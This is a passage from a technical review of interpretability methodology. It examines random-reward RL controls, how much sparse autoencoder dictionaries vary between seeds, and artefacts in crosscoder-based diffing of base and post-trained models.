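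Contamination can't explain every case, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens later, after its developers had switched to a more selective mix of data. They trained both checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, and did 16 runs of 500 updates each per combination.

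| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint in training | Accuracy at the start | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same data, whichever model had written the answers. Both checkpoints trained on the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance, so Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for this difference. Mao and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on abilities the model already has but doesn't yet use reliably.

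Gains varied widely between runs. In the second row, the run that reached 80 percent gained 66.5 points, which accounts for 4.2 points of the 4.5-point average gain across 16 runs. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points each on average. When the later checkpoint generated new answers during training, four of eight runs ended between 59 and 77.5 percent and produced most of the average gain of 26.8 points. Across twelve checkpoints from this period of training, the average effect ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three of them.

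This unevenness may reconcile the theory with the gains. Random rewards don't push the model in a consistent direction, so it drifts, and where it ends up depends on the seed. If the model is already close to parameter settings that would let it use its arithmetic better, some runs will reach them by chance, but otherwise the drift won't help.

### Are random rewards a content-free control?

Mao and colleagues prove that independent random rewards carry no information about correctness, in the strict sense that replacing the answer key with a completely different one would not change the probability of any possible course of training.

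Even when rewards are random, the prompt can affect what the model learns. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and tried two kinds of prompt with the same OLMo-2 checkpoint, which began at 20.5 percent accuracy. When the prompt still asked the model to solve a mathematics problem, show its reasoning and give a number, the best of 32 runs ended at 68.5 percent. When the prompt consisted only of random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent throughout. The instruction contains no problem or answer, but it makes the model produce mathematical reasoning, which random rewards can then strengthen.

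So a random-reward run can teach the model much of what real RL teaches. Suppose both runs leave the model with the same CKA to the base model, and the two changes also point in the same direction. For a model like Qwen2.5-Math, this would show that the change doesn't depend on correct rewards. It wouldn't show that real RL had only a trivial effect, since the random-reward run may also have gained 20 points. Yan and colleagues found a similar overlap in behaviour on LiveMathBench, where correct, incorrect and random rewards led to improvement on largely the same questions. They attribute this to better formatting and better use of existing abilities.

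The control can also differ from real RL in the amount of noise. GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of answers that all receive the same reward. With eight answers per question, this happens less than 1 percent of the time if rewards are coin tosses. With a correct checker, it happens about 66 percent of the time on a question the model answers correctly 95 percent of the time. Over the same number of steps, random rewards may therefore produce many more updates that come purely from noise.

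Updates from random rewards mostly cancel out. Because the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, 500 independent steps in random directions move a model roughly as far as 22 steps of the same size in one direction. RL with real rewards could easily move the weights further just because its updates point in similar directions. Memorising random labels pushes the weights in a consistent direction and tends to set a high baseline for a pretrained model, while random rewards often set a low one.

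A study that uses random rewards as a control should report the trained model's accuracy alongside the similarity score, and give the results of every run instead of the average or the best. If only some runs improved, comparing the internals of the two groups separately would be more useful than pooling them. The runs without improvement show how much reward noise changes the model, and the others show what the model can learn from its own answers without being told which are right. Prompts made only of random tokens would come closer to a content-free control, but they would also change the inputs, so the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of the reward.

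## How much sparse dictionaries differ from run to run

Counting features adds a source of noise that CKA doesn't have, because many latents don't match between two SAEs trained on the same unchanged model. The overlap between two such SAEs is the baseline for any claim that a stage removed or added features.

### Why two dictionaries disagree

An SAE starts with random directions, and many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. Paulo and Belrose explain that the loss is nonconvex, so it has many local minima, and the random start influences which one a run reaches.

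Runs disagree partly because a dictionary doesn't have room for every feature. One run may use a latent for percent signs in financial reports, and another may use it for a particular kind of legal citation. Two dictionaries can also divide the same part of activation space differently. For example, if some activations fill a plane evenly, three directions 120 degrees apart can rebuild any point in it with at most two latents active. The same three directions turned by 60 degrees work just as well, but each is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.5. The two dictionaries therefore have zero overlap at the usual threshold of 0.7.

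### Matching latents

Nearest-neighbour matching and the Hungarian algorithm can give different counts of shared latents. Suppose latents A1 and A2 have cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with the same latent B1 in the other dictionary, and all other cosines are low. Nearest-neighbour matching counts both A1 and A2 as shared. The Hungarian algorithm can match B1 only once, so it pairs B1 with A1, leaves A2 with a poor match, and counts only A1 as shared.

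Such cases seem to be rare in practice. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both methods and found that the two sets of matched latents were almost identical (their intersection was 97.8 percent of their union). They prefer nearest neighbours because it takes far less computation and treats each latent separately.

The definition of overlap probably matters more than the matching algorithm. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures side by side:

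- **Mean max cosine** is the average cosine between each latent and its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary.
- **Fraction paired** is the share of latents whose nearest neighbour has a cosine above 0.7.
- **Shared features** is the stricter criterion of Paulo and Belrose, which also takes the encoder vectors into account.

The three measures can make the same pair of dictionaries look quite different. A mean max cosine of 0.6 could come from latents that all match moderately well, or from a mixture of near-perfect matches and unrelated pairs. Paulo and Belrose found something closer to a mixture, with an average cosine of 0.72 for latents whose encoder and decoder pairings agreed and 0.33 for the others.

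### Is 0.7 a high threshold?

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which may not sound very close, but it is far beyond what random directions reach by chance. The best match for a given direction among $N$ random ones in $d$ dimensions has an expected cosine of at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{d}}$$

For 32,768 latents in 768 dimensions, this is 0.16, or 0.17 if opposite directions also count as matches. (This is a calculation for ideal random directions, not a measurement.)

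The latents of a real dictionary aren't spread evenly, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic null in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They randomly rotated one of two trained dictionaries, which keeps the angles between its own latents but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. After rotation, no pair reached 0.7.

This null could still miss chance matches if both dictionaries crowd many latents into the same small region, because the rotation moves that region. In an extreme case, if 300 random latents lay in a ten-dimensional region, a new random direction from that region would match one of them at 0.7 about 92 percent of the time. To rule this out, Lim and colleagues checked whether matched latents respond to the same text. The activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, while a latent's second-best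 match had a correlation of at most 0.03. In these dictionaries, a match in direction therefore usually means that both runs found the same feature. A comparison between stages can apply the same check by running both models on the same texts.

The exact threshold still affects the result. When Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, required a fit equivalent to a cosine of 0.9, only 20 percent of decoder directions could be matched with a single latent from another seed. A study should therefore show how overlap between stages and overlap within one model both change as the threshold rises.

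### Forty-two percent

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP block of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. By their strict criterion, the two SAEs shared 42 percent of their latents.

The number of unmatched latents fell only slowly as more runs were added. With nine SAEs, about 35 percent of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the trend much better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that some latents would remain unique however many SAEs one trained, but it is an extrapolation from nine runs.

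For dictionaries with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the overlap between runs was only 30 percent. Within Pythia, a larger dictionary or more active latents per token lowered the overlap, and longer training raised it. Overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers but lower in the early layers and the last layer.

According to Paulo and Belrose, earlier work on GPT-2 found much higher figures, with more than 90 percent of latents shared between seeds. One study they cite, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), found that ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 learned similar features from different seeds.

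Much of the difference probably comes from the type of SAE. The earlier studies used ReLU SAEs, which set negative latent activations to zero and are trained with a penalty on the total activation (the L1 penalty) to keep most latents inactive. The newer SAEs use TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. When Paulo and Belrose compared types directly on GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more between runs.

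They also point out that the earlier dictionaries were smaller. This is only partly true of the one Braun and colleagues used, which began with 46,080 latents and still had about 26,000 in use in the SAE compared across seeds. Braun and colleagues also used a looser criterion, because they looked at the nearest decoder direction without requiring the encoders to agree.

The similarity between seeds also depends on what the SAE is trained to reproduce. When Braun and colleagues trained SAEs to preserve the model's final predictions instead of the layer's activations, different seeds produced quite different features. When they added a requirement to reproduce the activations of later layers, the features were again similar across seeds.

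Many unmatched latents look meaningful. In one of Paulo and Belrose's examples, a latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. An automatically written explanation predicted its activity with a score of 0.865, yet its cosine similarity with its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. A second SAE trained on the same base model would also contain clear, interpretable latents with no counterpart in the first, so finding one in the post-trained model's SAE does not show that the training stage created it.

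### How often a latent reappears

A single overlap figure doesn't show which latents one can rely on. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore estimated a reappearance probability for each latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and chose one as the anchor. For each latent $i$ in the anchor, they counted the other dictionaries that contained a latent with a cosine of at least 0.7:

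$$\hat p_i=\frac{\text{number of other runs with a match for latent } i}{95}$$

They call a latent stable if $\hat p_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. With 95 comparisons, a stable latent has a match in at least 91 runs and an unstable one in at most four. Many latents reappeared in almost every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

The average of $\hat p_i$ was about 0.75, which is also the expected overlap between the anchor and one other run. This is much higher than the 42 percent for Pythia, but the two experiments differ in model, dictionary size and training length, and Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions. The overlap from one experiment therefore can't serve as a baseline for all others.

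The type of SAE made a large difference, as these results for GPT-2 layer 7 show:

| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK (one limit for a whole batch) | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
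| HierarchicalTopK (several limits at once) | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

ReLU SAEs are the most reproducible but explain less of the variance in the activations. A baseline measured on one type of SAE therefore can't be used for another. Small differences in the table deserve some caution, because the paper also gives 8.0 percent unstable and 44.7 percent stable for what appears to be the same TopK setting with 64 active latents.

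The share of unstable latents also depends on layer and dictionary size. In GPT-2 dictionaries of 16,384 latents, 22 percent were unstable at layer 4 but 3 percent at layer 10. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the unstable share rose from 6 to 47 percent when the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents. At layer 4 of GPT-2, the same increase in size lowered it from 22 to 9 percent. Larger dictionaries are therefore not always less reproducible, although one might have concluded that they are from Paulo and Belrose's results alone.

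Lim and colleagues found that stability changed even more sharply with sparsity. They trained three SAEs per setting on Pythia-70m and counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both other runs. About 64 percent of latents were stable with 64 active per token, 56 percent with 128, and only 3.4 percent with 256. In the 256 setting, 69 percent of latents never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16 percent were stable.

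Longer training reduces the differences between runs only up to a point. In their main GPT-2 setting, Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early and then levelled off near 8 percent, while the stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. When comparing stages, the SAEs on both models should be trained on the same number of tokens, since a difference in training length could look like a difference between the models.

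### What unstable latents contribute

If unstable latents matter little to the model, losing them between stages is less worrying than the raw count suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much they matter by removing latents from the SAE's reconstruction of GPT-2's activations. Stable latents fire more often (on 0.44 percent of tokens, compared with 0.18 percent for unstable ones), so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one.

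Removing the unstable latents barely changed the variance explained, while removing far fewer stable ones lowered it substantially. When the researchers fed the resulting reconstructions back into GPT-2, removing stable latents also worsened its predictions much more than removing unstable ones.

Unstable latents typically respond to fragments such as "Tro" at the start of a word, whereas stable ones more often respond to constructions or groups of related words. Among latents with good automatic explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of explanations for unstable latents and 11.3 percent for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1 percent of explanations for unstable latents and 32.0 percent for stable ones.

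Independent evidence suggests that reproducible latents are more likely to be real. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared SAEs with a known set of input features. Latents that were more similar across two SAEs were also closer to the known features, with a correlation of 0.625, which is a clear tendency with many exceptions.

Unstable latents can still be useful. Gerasimov and colleagues built a new dictionary from the most reproducible latents of many runs and then trained it a little further. Some of its latents drifted towards directions with lower reappearance probabilities, and they conclude that such directions can help with reconstruction. Even if unstable latents have small effects on average, a rare one could matter a great deal on particular inputs, and a training stage might well target those inputs.

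### Different axes for the same subspace

Another dictionary may lack an unstable latent but still carry the same information. The plane with three rotated directions is an example of this basis ambiguity, and Gerasimov and colleagues looked for something similar in GPT-2.

All the unstable decoder directions from one run span a subspace whose main directions explained the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as those runs' own main directions did. The unstable latents therefore occupied much the same subspace in each run, even though the individual latents differed.

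The researchers then built artificial data to test whether ambiguity alone could produce this pattern. They created 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 general features in almost every run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared with a probability of about 0.25.

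The artificial case shows that the mechanism works, but it is far more extreme than GPT-2. In GPT-2, the unstable latents had an effective rank of about 59 to 65 percent of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80 percent for stable latents. That is still 450 to 500 dimensions, far more than the two of a plane. The main directions of the activations might also make any large group of latents span similar regions in different runs. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises from basis ambiguity.

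Li gives further evidence that dictionaries share more than one-to-one matching detects. He compared attribution graphs, which record how strongly each latent at one layer influences each latent at the next. With one-to-one matching, a graph from one seed reproduced 22 percent of the squared size of a graph from another. Matching each latent to a combination of up to 32 latents from the other run raised this to 57 percent. These were small SAEs on Pythia-70M, but we would expect this improvement if different runs often represent the same structure along different axes.

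So when two training stages are compared, a latent without a match hasn't necessarily disappeared. A researcher can test whether a combination of latents from the other dictionary reproduces its direction, then compare the fit with the result of the same test between two base-model SAEs. A good fit alone is weak evidence, because a combination of many latents can approximate almost any direction.

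### SAEs on a random transformer

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 network with random weights, a control motivated by the dead-salmon argument. The share of stable latents was much smaller than for the trained network, and most latents were unstable across a wide range of matching thresholds. Automatic explanations of the random network's latents could still score highly, as Heap and colleagues had reported in 2025. Reproducibility therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, but interpretability scores did not reliably do so.

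The overlap between two SAEs trained on the same model depends on that model as well as on the SAE training method. A training stage could make activations easier or harder to divide into reproducible features. With identical SAE settings, the overlap might be, for example, 42 percent within the base model but only 35 percent within the post-trained model, so it is safer to measure the baseline overlap in both.

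### Thirty-six percent between stages

Suppose two SAEs on the base model share only 42 percent of their latents, while an SAE on the base model and one on the post-trained model share 36 percent (an invented figure). The training stage then accounts for a drop of at most six points, and the overlap is 86 percent (36/42) of what one would find with no change at all. Comparing the 36 percent with 100 percent instead would wrongly suggest that the stage had replaced almost two thirds of the model's features.

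If the overlap within the post-trained model is also known, one can normalise by both:

$$R=\frac{O_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{O_{\text{base}}\;O_{\text{post}}}}$$

Here $O_{\text{between}}$ is the average overlap between the stages, and the other two are the averages within each model. A simple model of SAE training explains the square root. Let $a_i$ be the probability that an SAE on the base model learns feature $i$, and $c_i$ the probability for the post-trained model. If all dictionaries have $F$ latents, runs are independent and every match is clear-cut, then

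$$O_{\text{base}}=\frac{\sum_i a_i^2}{F},\qquad O_{\text{post}}=\frac{\sum_i c_i^2}{F},\qquad O_{\text{between}}=\frac{\sum_i a_ic_i}{F}$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $R$ can't exceed 1, and it equals 1 only if every feature is as easy to find after the stage as before. If the overlap is 42 percent in the base model, 40 percent in the post-trained model, and 36 percent between stages, then $R=0.88$.

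The within-model and between-stage comparisons have to vary the same things. If the SAEs for the two stages differ in seed and data order, the two SAEs trained on the base model should too. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the data order fixed. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes latents easier to match, so the resulting overlap would be too strict a baseline for SAEs trained with different data orders.

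*FaithfulSAE* (2025), cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, found that SAEs also agree better across seeds when they are trained on text that the model itself generated. But if each SAE were trained on its own model's text, the overlap between stages would also reflect differences in the text, so both SAEs should normally be trained on the same documents.

One pair of SAEs is also too few, because overlap varies from pair to pair. A gap of six points means little if overlap ranges from 37 to 47 percent among base-model pairs. Training three SAEs on each model gives three pairs within each model and nine across the two models, although pairs that share an SAE aren't independent.

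Even a reliable value of 86 percent doesn't mean that 14 percent of the features vanished. In the invented example below, a dictionary has 1,000 latents in three groups, and either of two very different training stages reduces its expected overlap from 42 to 36 percent, which is about 86 percent of the original overlap.

| Group of latents | Number | Expected matches in another base-model SAE | After a stage that removes 60 reproducible features | After a stage that removes none but makes some harder to find |
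|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reappear in every run | 300 | 300 | 240 | 300 |
| Reappear in half of the runs | 240 | 120 | 120 | 60 |
| Never reappear | 460 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **420** | **360** | **360** |

The stage has removed a fifth of the reliable latents in the first case and none in the second. This difference shows up in the first row but not in the total.

### Following only the reproducible latents

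A sharper test therefore follows only those latents that nearly every base-model run finds. It combines the reappearance probability with a comparison between stages:

1. Train several SAEs on the base model with different seeds, choose one as the anchor, and compute the reappearance probability of each of its latents.
2. Keep only the latents with a probability of at least 0.95.
3. Train several SAEs on the post-trained model with the same settings.
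4. For each latent from step 2, count how many of these SAEs contain a match.

A latent that reappears in nearly every base-model run but in none of the post-trained runs is a good candidate for a feature that the training stage removed or changed considerably. The same test can identify candidates for new features if it starts from an anchor on the post-trained model.

One SAE trained on the post-trained model isn't enough to show that the stage removed a latent. Suppose each of 5,000 latents has a 0.95 probability of reappearing in a new dictionary. Even if the stage changed nothing, about 250 would be missing from any single one. If a latent counts as lost only when it is missing from three independent dictionaries, the expected number of false losses falls to $5{,}000\times0.05^3\approx0.6$.

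The number of base-model runs matters just as much, because chance can make a latent look more stable than it is. A latent with a true 0.8 probability of having a match in any one run will have a match in all of five comparison runs about a third of the time, but in all of 20 only about 1 percent of the time. A researcher can correct for this by selecting the stable latents with one set of base-model SAEs and measuring how often they reappear in a second, held-back set. That rate is the baseline for their reappearance rate in the post-trained model. Using the selection runs as the baseline would make post-training look more destructive than it was.

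Latents near the cosine threshold can also cause false losses. Suppose a latent usually matches its counterpart in other base-model runs with a cosine of 0.73, and the training stage rotates the underlying direction by 20 degrees. If the rotation is unrelated to the run-to-run difference, the expected cosine falls to about 0.73 × 0.94, or 0.69, which is below the 0.7 threshold, so the latent no longer counts as shared. Whether a 20-degree rotation amounts to a new feature is debatable, so it helps to report the cosines of the lost latents as well as their number. Cosines clustered just below 0.7 suggest that the features drifted, while cosines around 0.2 suggest that they disappeared.

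The test excludes unstable latents, which made up about half of the dictionary in the main GPT-2 setting. These latents fire less often and tend to be more specific. If a stage mainly changed rare features, the stable latents might all survive, and the test would show almost no change. A positive result, such as 400 lost latents out of 5,000, is therefore stronger evidence of change than a result near zero is of no change.

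Training dozens of SAEs on a large model takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues trained a classifier to identify stable latents from six statistics of a single SAE. In 87 percent of cases, it ranked a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one. The most predictive statistic was crowding, meaning how close a latent's direction is to those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded latents were more reproducible than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected.

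A classifier trained on Pythia-70m worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it initially did worse than chance, but it reached 77 percent after the researchers rescaled the statistics to the new model. The classifier could help decide which latents to examine in a large base model. Lim and colleagues didn't test whether it still works after post-training, so it can't replace repeated SAEs on the post-trained model.

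### Sharing a seed or a starting dictionary

Researchers can make two dictionaries agree more by giving them the same starting weights. They can use the same seed for both SAEs, or initialise the post-trained model's SAE with the finished weights of the base model's SAE, which also saves computation. But both methods bias the comparison towards persistence rather than change, because the two dictionaries start out identical.

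Research on archetypal SAEs shows how large this bias can be. These SAEs build their directions from points in the training data to make the dictionary more stable, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) argues that their stability comes from the shared starting point instead. Giving ordinary TopK SAEs the same fixed start, computed by clustering the activations, reduced the difference between runs from 0.433 to 0.068 for an image model and from 0.200 to 0.112 for Pythia-160m, on a score where lower values mean more similar dictionaries. The original archetypal SAEs scored 0.243 and 0.170, so they varied more between runs than the ordinary SAEs with a fixed start.

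The same issue affects Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection of SAEs for many layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Balagansky and colleagues had found good matches between latents in its adjacent layers. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind interpretability team, in personal communication, that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed. They think the good matches probably depend on this. Comparisons of Gemma Scope dictionaries from two checkpoints are likely to have the same bias.

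Changing only the order of the training data can make two SAEs quite different, even when they start from the same weights. Li trained one such pair, and one-to-one matching reproduced 35 percent of an attribution graph, compared with 22 percent for pairs with different initial weights. How much shared initial weights increase agreement probably depends on how long the SAEs train and how far they move from their starting point.

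Starting from the finished dictionary can also make a removed feature appear to survive. If a stage removes a feature, the corresponding latent may never fire on the post-trained model. In a TopK SAE, a latent that doesn't fire gets no signal from the ordinary reconstruction loss, so its direction hardly changes and matches the original almost perfectly. Many SAEs reduce this problem with an extra loss that revives inactive latents. A latent should therefore count as surviving only if it still fires, preferably on the same tokens as before.

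A shared initialization can be useful if the baseline uses it too. If the SAE for the post-trained model starts from the finished base-model SAE, the control should start there as well and train for equally long on new activations from the base model. If, for example, 94 percent of latents still match in the control and 83 percent match after the training stage (invented figures), only the 11-point difference is meaningful. If the SAEs instead share only a random seed, the control needs a different data order or different text, because otherwise the two base-model runs would be identical and the baseline would contain no noise.

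A better alternative might be to train SAEs that learn similar dictionaries without a shared start. *Aligned Training* (2026) constrains each latent's encoder and decoder vectors to have a dot product of 1. On Gemma 2 2B, this made dictionaries from different seeds more similar throughout training. Greater overlap between dictionaries trained on the same model makes a real difference between stages easier to detect, and unlike a shared start, the constraint doesn't bias the comparison towards finding that features persist.

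One can also avoid training a second dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) applies the original model's SAE to fine-tuned versions of an image-and-text model and reports feature overlap alongside CKA. Because both models share a dictionary, overlap measures whether they use the same latents, and an unchanged model would score exactly 100 percent. But the old dictionary has no latents for new features, so these end up in the SAE's reconstruction error. The paper therefore also reports the share of variance left unexplained, which was at most 25 percent for the fine-tuned models. To judge whether fine-tuning added anything, one would compare this share with the same SAE's error on the original model and on a copy of that model given an equal amount of ordinary further training.

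## False positives when one dictionary is trained on both stages

A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on both models, so there are no separate dictionaries to match. Each latent has one direction for the base model and one for the post-trained model, and researchers can compare the two directly. The seed still affects which latents the crosscoder learns.

If a feature exists only in the post-trained model, the base direction of its latent has nothing to rebuild, and training should shrink that direction to zero. Minder and colleagues, who compare base models with their chat versions, turn the two lengths into a score:

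$$\Delta=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

A latent counts as "chat-only" if its score is at least 0.9, which means its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. With the original training loss, 3,176 latents were chat-only and 1,437 were base-only. They report that most of the chat-only latents weren't interpretable and seemed like noise, so the count alone doesn't show that chat training added thousands of features.

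### How a shared feature comes to look new

The original loss keeps latents sparse with an L1 penalty, which multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of its two directions' lengths. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that adding the lengths separately encourages latents that belong to only one model, while a single length computed over both directions together doesn't. Minder and colleagues show two ways the penalty can also make shared features look exclusive to one model.

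They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 whenever its feature is present, and the feature has strength $b$ in one of the models. With squared reconstruction error and a penalty weight of $\lambda$, training looks for the length $d$ that minimises

$$(b-d)^2+\lambda d,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad d=\max\left(b-\tfrac{\lambda}{2},\,0\right)$$

In a hypothetical example with $\lambda=0.6$, a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. The penalty shortens the chat direction to 0.7 and the base direction to exactly 0. The latent then scores 1, but the true strengths would give 0.85, which is below the chat-only threshold.

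In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one feature with separate latents for the two models. If both models use the same direction for a feature, the crosscoder can learn either one shared latent or a chat-only and a base-only latent that fire together. The L1 penalty adds up the same two decoder vector lengths either way, so the loss doesn't favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose directions had a cosine above 0.9. About 60 percent of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts, so some of them may reflect a real change in when the model uses a feature, though not a new feature.

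A similar effect may explain a result from Anthropic's models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents in the base and fine-tuned models, and the interpretable ones activated in similar contexts. If fine-tuning had mainly added features, the fine-tuned model would be expected to have more. In a simulation, they gave two models the same features but let some activate at different times in each model. The crosscoder represented features that rarely activated in both models at once as exclusive, in equal numbers on each side.

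### Latent scaling

To find out which chat-only latents are real, Minder and colleagues measure how well each one explains the base model's activations. For latent $j$, with activation $f_j$, they look for the multiple $\beta$ of its chat contribution (its activation times its chat direction) that best fits the activations $h^m$ of model $m$:

$$\beta_j^{m}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\left\lVert\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{m}(x_i)\right\rVert^2,\qquad \nu_j=\frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

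In a simple case where the latent is either on or off, $\beta$ is the feature's strength times the probability that the feature is present when the latent fires. A ratio $\nu$ near 0 means the base model lacks the feature, and one near 1 means both models have it to the same degree.

Two versions of the ratio separate the two artefacts:

- **Error ratio.** The latent is fitted to the part of each model's activations that the other latents fail to rebuild. A high value points to complete shrinkage, because the base model contains the feature but the crosscoder has left it out.
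- **Reconstruction ratio.** The latent is fitted to the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model. A high value points to latent decoupling, because other latents already supply the feature to the base model.

Minder and colleagues then retrained the crosscoder with a BatchTopK loss, which keeps only the strongest latent activations in each batch, on average 100 per token. This loss doesn't penalise length, so it puts no direct pressure on a weak base direction to shrink to zero. It also discourages decoupling, because two latents for one feature take up two of the available places. In the results below, a chat-only latent counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6. (For the last two pairs, "chat-only" means specific to the model after the extra training.)

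| Models compared | L1: chat-only | L1: false | BatchTopK: chat-only | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model, before and after further RL | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

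The narrowest training stage had the highest share of false latents. A researcher who used the L1 crosscoder on the RL stage would have reported 59 new features, only one of which would have passed the check.

The cut-off of 0.6 is fairly lenient. In the Gemma comparison, only 13 latents from the L1 crosscoder had ratios below 0.2, compared with 301 from the BatchTopK crosscoder. BatchTopK therefore produced more latents that are clearly specific to the chat model, even though far fewer of its latents met the length criterion.

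### The opposite bias

A count of zero from a BatchTopK crosscoder doesn't show that a stage added nothing, because this loss favours shared latents. Minder and colleagues give an example in which a shared latent reduces the error by 0.6 in each model (1.2 in total), while an exclusive latent reduces it by 1.0 in only one model. If there is room for only one of them, the loss is lower with the shared latent. In the RL comparison, 22 latents had ratios below 0.6 even though none met the length criterion.

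Features also compete for a limited number of latents, which affects which of them get exclusive latents. In Anthropic's models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated contexts. Their simulations reproduced the high firing rate when the number of latents was similar to the number of true features (1,024 latents for 700 features), but not when it was many times larger. A rare new feature may therefore be unlikely to get a latent.

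Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, counter this bias by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. In simulations with known features, their crosscoder found more of the truly exclusive features but usually produced more false positives too. They consider this worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than checking a false one. But the number of exclusive latents is fixed before training and would be the same even for two identical models, so it can't be used to measure how much a training stage changed the model.

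Dumas and colleagues suggest training an ordinary SAE on the difference between the base and chat models' activations. In their tests, this SAE closed 88 percent of the gap between the two models' next-token predictions, and the crosscoder closed 60 percent. The part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed about 60 percent, so a count of the crosscoder's latents misses much of what chat training changed.

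### Two copies of the same model

Latent scaling tests individual latents, but it doesn't show how many differences a method would report if none existed. The direct null for a crosscoder is to train it on two copies of the same model and count the latents it assigns to only one copy.

In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) ran this test on their own method, which they designed to find the small changes left by narrow fine-tuning. Such a method might also find differences that aren't there. Delta-Crosscoder uses BatchTopK and reserves 80 percent of the dictionary for latents that may differ between the models. An extra loss term trains these latents to predict the difference between the two models' activations. Part of the training text is prompts with replies from one model or the other, and both models process all of these replies.

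For the null, the researchers used two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their length score divides the length of one of a latent's two directions by the sum of both lengths, so equal lengths give 0.5. All the non-shared latents scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so a latent's two directions differed in length by about 3 percent at most. None of the latents had a systematic effect when used to steer the model.

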